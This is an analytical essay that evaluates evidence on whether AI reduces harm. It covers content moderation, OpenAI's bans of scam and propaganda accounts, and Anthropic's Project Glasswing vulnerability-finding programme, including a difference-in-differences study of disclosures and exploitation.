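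This study uses a difference-in-differences design, and its outcome is crimes against people, which no platform's moderation system counts. The effect is small, but it is only the difference between more and less exposed places, so the total effect was larger if the law also reduced attacks in towns with little far-right activity. The 2023 version of the paper, by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, reported a 4% fall in the toxicity of refugee-related tweets by far-right users. Use of the moderated platforms increased after the law, which is some evidence that users did not leave in large numbers, though the most violent ones could still have left.

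In an earlier paper, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2017), Müller and Schwarz showed that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks in towns with high social media use. They then used Facebook and internet outages as a natural experiment, because if the posts helped to cause attacks, the link should weaken when people could not read them.

NetzDG required platforms to remove posts but not to use AI. The German evidence therefore supports the claim that moderation can prevent violence, but it provides little information about how much an AI system adds to the work of human moderators. To measure that, a platform would need to compare places or languages that got the AI system at different times.

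### Banned accounts at AI developers

AI developers also moderate their own products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it has banned for helping with scams, hacking or covert propaganda. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network is a group of accounts that OpenAI's investigators believe belong together, so the figure counts investigations, each of which could involve one hacker with several accounts or a criminal business with hundreds of staff.

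OpenAI also decides which uses are malicious, and admits that this is often hard. Translating a text or building a website may be innocent or part of a fraud, so OpenAI's investigators look for patterns across many conversations. They will miss criminals whose requests look ordinary, and outsiders cannot check the cases they do find.

Some reports include information about outcomes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rates two Chinese propaganda campaigns lowest on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, because their posts got little or no engagement. Banning the accounts behind them probably prevented very little harm. In contrast, Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that one dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Ending that scam would have prevented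 real harm, but closing its ChatGPT accounts may not have ended it.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a Russian operation with far more reach, which ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Losing ChatGPT would therefore have slowed their internal reporting. Publishing the case may have hurt them more, since the think tank's local employees apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group.

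OpenAI's reassurances about its models make its claims about bans harder to support. In several hacking cases, the company found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the attackers abilities beyond what they could get from public sources. If that is right, the attackers could easily carry on without it. Bans may still help against scams, where OpenAI says criminals mostly use AI to work faster and on a larger scale.

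Displacement is easy because rival models are readily available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use several models at different stages of an operation. One propaganda group that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 was later caught using the models of Anthropic, a rival developer. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) adds that large scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption.

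Sharing information can make a ban more effective. IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a scam network in Cambodia that OpenAI found through a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the network's accounts and passed information to other companies. OpenAI does not know how much the victims lost, though some scammers mentioned losses of thousands of dollars in their chats.

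A better test would follow the scammers after the ban. Investigators could track messages from linked phone numbers or payments into linked cryptocurrency accounts, as analysts do for ransomware gangs, and compare them with those of networks that OpenAI had found but not yet banned. If investigators have more leads than they can handle, they could pursue similar cases in random order without making more of them wait.

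### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. The company published this estimate in October 2025 and has expressed it in different units. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* says three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. OpenAI's *Event Recap* instead compares scam-detection "interactions" with scammers' attempts. The newsletter also reports about 15 million messages a month that check for scams. One person may send five messages about the same email, so counting people and counting messages can give very different ratios.

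OpenAI did the classifying. It can easily identify someone who pastes in a text message and asks whether it is a scam, but a scammer who asks for a polite message in Spanish looks like any other customer. If OpenAI misses half of the scammers' uses, the true ratio of scam checks to scammers' uses is 1.5 to 1.

Even an exact ratio of protective to harmful uses would not show whether ChatGPT reduces fraud, because one use by a scammer can reach many people. Suppose 300 people use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages, and six of them would have lost money without its advice. Suppose also that scammers use it 100 times, each time to write a message that they send to 1,000 people. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, and a tenth of those victims would not have fallen for a clumsier message, ChatGPT has prevented six losses and added ten, even though protective uses outnumber harmful ones by three to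 one. If it had prevented 15 losses instead of six, it would have reduced fraud overall.

AI probably saves only a small share of the people who ask it about a message from being scammed, because they are already suspicious and many would otherwise have ignored the message, searched the web or asked a relative. Victims who trust the scammer have no reason to check. According to a survey in the newsletter, 78% of older Americans worry about scams but only 16% have used AI to spot one, compared with 36% of all adults.

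OpenAI has a good opportunity to measure the benefit through its work with AARP, an organisation for older Americans, to teach people to use ChatGPT to spot scams. AARP could offer the lessons to a randomly chosen half of its interested members a year before the rest, then ask both halves how much they had lost to scams, or check with their banks if the members agreed. If 5% would normally lose money in a year and the offer of lessons cut that to 4.5%, the trial would need about 28,000 people in each half.

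## Project Glasswing: early access to a frontier model as a natural experiment

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, aiming to repair widely used software before attackers had a model as good. This restriction created a group that wanted the model but could not have it. OpenAI has no such ready-made group for its scam checks, because anyone can open a ChatGPT account.

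The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. At launch, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more organisations. That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. The period in which only a few firms had this kind of model was therefore short.

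### Whose software each count covers

Anthropic's totals for the project differ mainly because they cover different software and different stages of checking.

| Figure | Software | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Products of about 50 partners | First month | Flaws rated high or critical |
| 129,000 | Products of partners that answered a survey | April to July | Verified flaws of any severity |
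| 5,500 | Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned | April to October | Verified flaws of any severity |
| 26,153 | Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned | Up to early September | Candidates, most of them unchecked |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The next two come from an October announcement reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The last comes from a public ledger of flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

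Part of the increase from 10,000 to 129,000 comes from including minor flaws in the second figure. By October, about 33,000 of the verified flaws were rated high or critical, roughly three times the May figure. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, since only some partners answered the survey. That would be reasonable if the other partners had found about as much as those that answered, but firms with little to report have less reason to respond.

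All of these are outputs. The May update also describes one outcome, in which the model helped a partner bank stop a $1.5 million fraudulent transfer. But the update is mostly about finding flaws, which do no harm unless someone exploits them.

### What happened to the open-source findings

Each entry in the ledger starts as a coded fingerprint, which commits Anthropic to the details of a finding without revealing them. Anthropic publishes the details after the maintainers have had time to make a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is the best-known outside analysis of the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws attackers are exploiting. A flood of mostly unimportant AI findings is good for that business, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

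Garrity found that maintainers had fixed 202 of the 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, by September. The figure is accurate, but its denominator makes the rate look low because it counts all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anybody checked it. Maintainers had fixed 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger showed as reported to them or fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches at the time, and Garrity could not explain the difference.

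More recent figures show the trend. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

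The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day over this period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The real position is somewhat better because many reports are recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The May update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average can only include patched flaws.

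Checking candidate flaws is the other bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without the firms' review.

Claude also overrated the severity of the flaws it found. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. That is consistent with Anthropic's May figures, in which reviewers confirmed that 62% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical were that serious. If Claude also rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, a similar correction would leave about 6,000 rated high or critical.

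Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and enters them again. But Anthropic's rate doesn't measure how many findings are useful, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

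Some of the findings provided no uplift. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the startup AISLE had found and repaired well before Anthropic's report. The longer a finding waits in Anthropic's queue, the more likely someone else is to fix the flaw first.

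### One vulnerability in curl

The data-transfer program curl is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it, so it was a hard test of the claim that Mythos Preview is better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, a low-severity one. According to Garrity, three of the others were false alarms and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

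In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing". He wrote that earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, though the first tools had many more easy bugs to find. But he praised the report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs, which included barely any false alarms.

This comparison with earlier tools comes close to measuring defensive uplift, but it doesn't show that earlier AI had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, which a community effort discovered after the Mythos report. One had been in the code for 25 years. The Mythos scan missed these flaws, so the results evidently depend on how hard people search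 as well as on which model they use.

AI can also find real bugs without finding important ones. In another AI scan of curl, 41 of 45 reports identified real problems, but Stenberg calls their severity "trivial" and observes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

Most software has had much less attention than curl. According to the May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is also with an earlier AI model, though Mozilla may have put more effort into the search with Mythos Preview.

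### A spike in disclosures

CVEs, the public records of software flaws, give a partial national picture. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted the CVEs rated high or critical that 21 large software organisations published. It found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement was about 490.

Such a rise could come from a better model or from more searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. It is less sure about finding flaws, for which it had no good benchmark. Earlier models were already good at that, and Project Glasswing came with a great deal of free computing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than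 other models. Epoch AI's evidence does not settle this, because without a comparison group, the effect of the model on the rise cannot be separated from the effect of the money spent on searching.

### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026), an economist at Queen Mary University of London, uses 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and makers of home routers, as a comparison group for 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM). Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models in September 2025, seven months before the launch, so none of the Chinese firms could join at any point.

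Because Anthropic decided which firms got early access, this case avoids one problem with the studies of Security Copilot and plate-reading cameras, whose buyers chose when to adopt. Anthropic's choice was still not random, since it wanted firms whose software many others depend on, and those firms have large security teams that can make good use of a new tool. As in the Copilot study, another change at those firms around the same time would distort the estimate.

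Mosk's basic equation covers October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products disclosed in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more disclosed flaws than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. Adding 1 to N keeps months with zero disclosures from being dropped, because zero has no logarithm. "Access" is 1 for the launch partners from April and for IBM from May, and 0 otherwise. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Project Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage.

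The estimate of β is 0.784, which means that disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). The firms with access had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so the estimate implies about 36 more per firm per month. The relative rise was about 150% for flaws that could do the most damage.

An event study makes the same comparison month by month, to show when the two groups began to differ. Mosk measured each month against February 2026, the last month before the launch partners had the model. In March, when the partners had the model but had not announced it, the gap was 0.36 on the log scale. It was 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of official access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that. A growing effect is plausible, because firms need time to check what a model finds and write the fixes.

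In the earlier months, the gap ranged from −0.48 to 0.03. In at least one of those months, the firms with access were about as far below their February level, relative to the Chinese firms, as they were above it in May. These differences were not distinguishable from chance in Mosk's test (p = 0.19), but with so few firms that is only modestly reassuring.

The placebo test is stronger. Mosk ran the same equation on the months around April 2025, as if the launch had happened a year earlier. The estimate was −0.034, a fall of about 3% that could easily be due to chance. So the method does not produce an effect every spring, and the two groups were not diverging that year. The test cannot rule out some other change that began in spring 2026.

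With only 13 treated firms, one or two could drive the result, so Mosk estimated the effect separately for each and tested whether the average of the 13 estimates differed from zero (p = 0.002). Leaving out any single firm gives an increase of between 100% and 140%. The change varied widely between firms. Google's disclosures rose from an average of 70 a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's went from 8.9 to 9.5. Giving more weight to firms with many flaws puts the increase at more than 200%.

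### Chinese disclosure rules

Chinese law complicates counts of flaws in Chinese products. Since September 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules would not bias the comparison if they stayed the same throughout, but tightening them in April 2026 would have lowered Chinese disclosures and inflated the estimate.

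Mosk looked for signs of that and found none. Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46, and independent organisations published 123, up from 99. If the authorities had clamped down, the vendors' figure should have fallen. Mosk acknowledges that these checks cannot detect flaws that never reached a public database.

Even if vendors' disclosure rules stay constant, these data can miss a change in how many flaws the vendors find. Before the launch, only 0.2% of the flaws in Chinese products were credited to the vendor's own staff, against 13% at the firms with access. If Huawei used a Chinese model to find and quietly repair hundreds of its own flaws in the summer of 2026, little of that work might appear in the data. Mosk's method would then attribute to Mythos Preview a lead that was partly a difference in disclosure.

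### Why the estimate falls to 40%

Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. With this comparison group, the estimate drops to 0.339, or about 40%. It narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold using the usual standard error, but meets it in the test based on 13 separate estimates (p = 0.031).

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The second comparison stops in May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined in the June expansion, so it covers only the first two months of access. In those two months, the gap relative to the Chinese firms averaged 0.38, or about 46%. Most of the extra disclosures came later.

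Non-Chinese firms also had better alternatives, because they could use the best public American models, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer in China. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. A firm that Anthropic turned down would have used something like GPT-5.5, so the 40% is the better guide to defensive uplift, at least for those two months.

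A third problem pushes the 40% down. Mosk treats the 26 firms as having no access before June, but Anthropic had also given the model to more than 40 organisations that it did not name at the launch. One of the 26 is Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, which had already found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, according to the May update. If other comparison firms also had access, the method subtracts some of the model's effect from the estimate.

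Cloudflare also shows how many bugs the public record misses. Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare CVE for April or May, despite those 2,000 bugs. A company that fixes its own online service usually doesn't need to tell customers to install anything.

Earlier models may account for part of the 120%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to everyone outside the barred countries. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and the estimated rise from February was about 57%. The split is uncertain because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, which counts towards the earlier change in the equation.

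### Who found the extra flaws

If access to the model caused the increase, the firms' own security teams should have found most of the additional flaws. Their finds grew the fastest, from about four a month per firm to 32, but that growth accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader definition.

Outsiders account for slightly more. Reports from outside the firms rose from 18 to 54 a month per firm. Some of these may have come from Anthropic or from partners examining one another's products. But reports from individual researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also tripled. These researchers may have been using public AI models, or looking harder because the subject was in the news. Much of the 120% therefore consists of flaws found by people without the model, and it is hard to see how giving the model to Google would directly cause that.

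This complicates Mosk's result about bug hunters, the independent researchers whom software companies pay for each flaw they report. He says in the abstract that outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in the treated firms' code. To get that figure, he followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024, and compared those who had worked on the treated firms' code with those who had worked on other code. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the treated firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Few researchers stopped working altogether.

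The effect is real in percentage terms but small in number. The 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on the treated firms' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. That comes to roughly three fewer reports a month for each of the 13 firms, while total outside reports to each firm rose by 36 because newcomers more than made up for the loss. Some of the decline may also predate the launch, because Mosk selected researchers who were active in 2024, and their work on the treated firms' code was already falling during 2025.

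This displacement among defenders is benign, because a researcher who gives up on Google's code and examines a smaller company's makes the smaller company safer. This diffusion of benefits means Mosk's comparison slightly understates the gain.

### Whether repairs kept up

The increase in discovered flaws could have slowed repairs. Mosk tested this using flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, an organisation that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to software vendors. Relative to other vendors, the firms with access fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

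These tests cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a large backlog of unfixed ones. Anthropic's figures suggest that one exists. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The two figures cover different sets of firms, and some repairs, like Cloudflare's, never produce a CVE, but the gap is still large. Mosk accepts that the capacity to fix flaws may be limiting what firms disclose.

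The experience of open-source maintainers also supports this. Companies can assign staff to repair their own code, but volunteers have to fit Anthropic's reports around their other commitments. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a public scanning tool for businesses, its customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 by the same date. The AI patches that failed 1Password's checks show that a patch does not always remove the flaw.

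### Dilution

Mosk measured whether attackers exploited the flaws, the outcome that matters to users of this software, with two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from CISA and one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the treated firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public.

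The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably. Adding flaws that no attacker uses lowers the share without preventing an attack, which Mosk calls dilution. In the invented figures below, an AI model adds 1,000 flaws to the 500 that a group of firms normally discloses each month.

| | Before | Dilution only | Attacks prevented |
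|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flaws exploited | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Share exploited | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The share falls steeply in the last two columns, but the last is the only one of the two where the model found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Only the count distinguishes the two cases.

The zero-day share is especially prone to dilution. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody detected an attack, but attackers have almost never been caught using the flaws that a model finds by reading code. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

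The body of Mosk's paper is more careful than its abstract, where he concludes that frontier AI "helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is literally correct, since defenders did fix flaws that nobody had yet exploited, but many readers will take it to mean that attackers would have exploited them otherwise. In the section on attackers, Mosk says that his evidence supports "the premise of pre-emption, but not pre-emption itself", because the number of zero-days did not fall. Pre-emption here means finding a flaw before an attacker does and so preventing its use.

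The evidence on the count is also too weak to establish a fall or a rise. For flaws exploited within three months, Mosk's estimate and its standard error are compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Exploitation is rare, with only about four zero-days a month across the 13 firms. The Chinese comparison is of little help, because attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication in the study window. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also surfaces a median of 175 days after publication, whereas for the treated firms it typically exists on the day of publication.

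Even the fall in the share is uncertain. It is statistically significant at one month but not at three when compared with the Chinese firms, and at three months but not at one when compared with the 26 other firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The Hacker News reports that Garrity's analysis of 300 CVEs credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing found that attackers had exploited two, or 0.67%. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of all flaws within three months. Two cases are too few to show whether attackers exploit AI-found flaws as often as other flaws or considerably less often.

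### A possible cost of disclosure

Attackers seemed about as likely to exploit the extra flaws as earlier ones, based on a widely used system that scores each flaw's likelihood of exploitation. The number of flaws with public attack code within three months of disclosure rose by about two thirds at the treated firms relative to the 26 other firms. Publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, and public attack code makes the flaw easier to exploit.

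Attackers don't seem to have taken advantage so far. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws from a longer list. That could change if AI makes attacks cheaper, since less profitable flaws would become worth exploiting.

A fix also protects only those who install it, and Mosk's data end when the vendor releases the fix. The May update reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Suppose a hospital's technicians can install 50 updates a month and vendors now issue 150. If the technicians choose badly, the hospital could be less safe than before, because attackers can read about the 100 flaws left unpatched.

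### What later data could show

Any fall in zero-days should come after the summer of 2026, because attackers had probably found most of the ones they used that summer before the launch. At four zero-days a month, and if only chance made the number vary, a study would need about a year of data on each side of the launch to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, and about three years on each side for a fall of 30%. By then attackers will have had comparable models for a long time, which could raise the number of zero-days even if Project Glasswing had prevented many.

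Anthropic could make a better study possible by publishing a list of every organisation that had access and when each one got it. Researchers could then remove firms like Cloudflare from the comparison group and treat the June expansion as a second experiment, comparing firms that joined in April with those that joined in June. To learn whether fixes reached users, they could scan the internet for machines still running the old versions, counting separately those with flaws found by AI and those with flaws found by other means.

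The ledger could provide the most direct test. Anthropic knows of thousands of real flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed, and it recorded the date it logged each one. Researchers could count how many of these flaws attackers discover independently before the details become public. If attackers used one in 100 within a year, the 629 patches in the November total would have kept them from using about six flaws a year. Six is probably too low, because maintainers are likely to fix the most dangerous flaws first. The estimate would still be more informative than the number of flaws found, because it would show how often attackers find the same ones.
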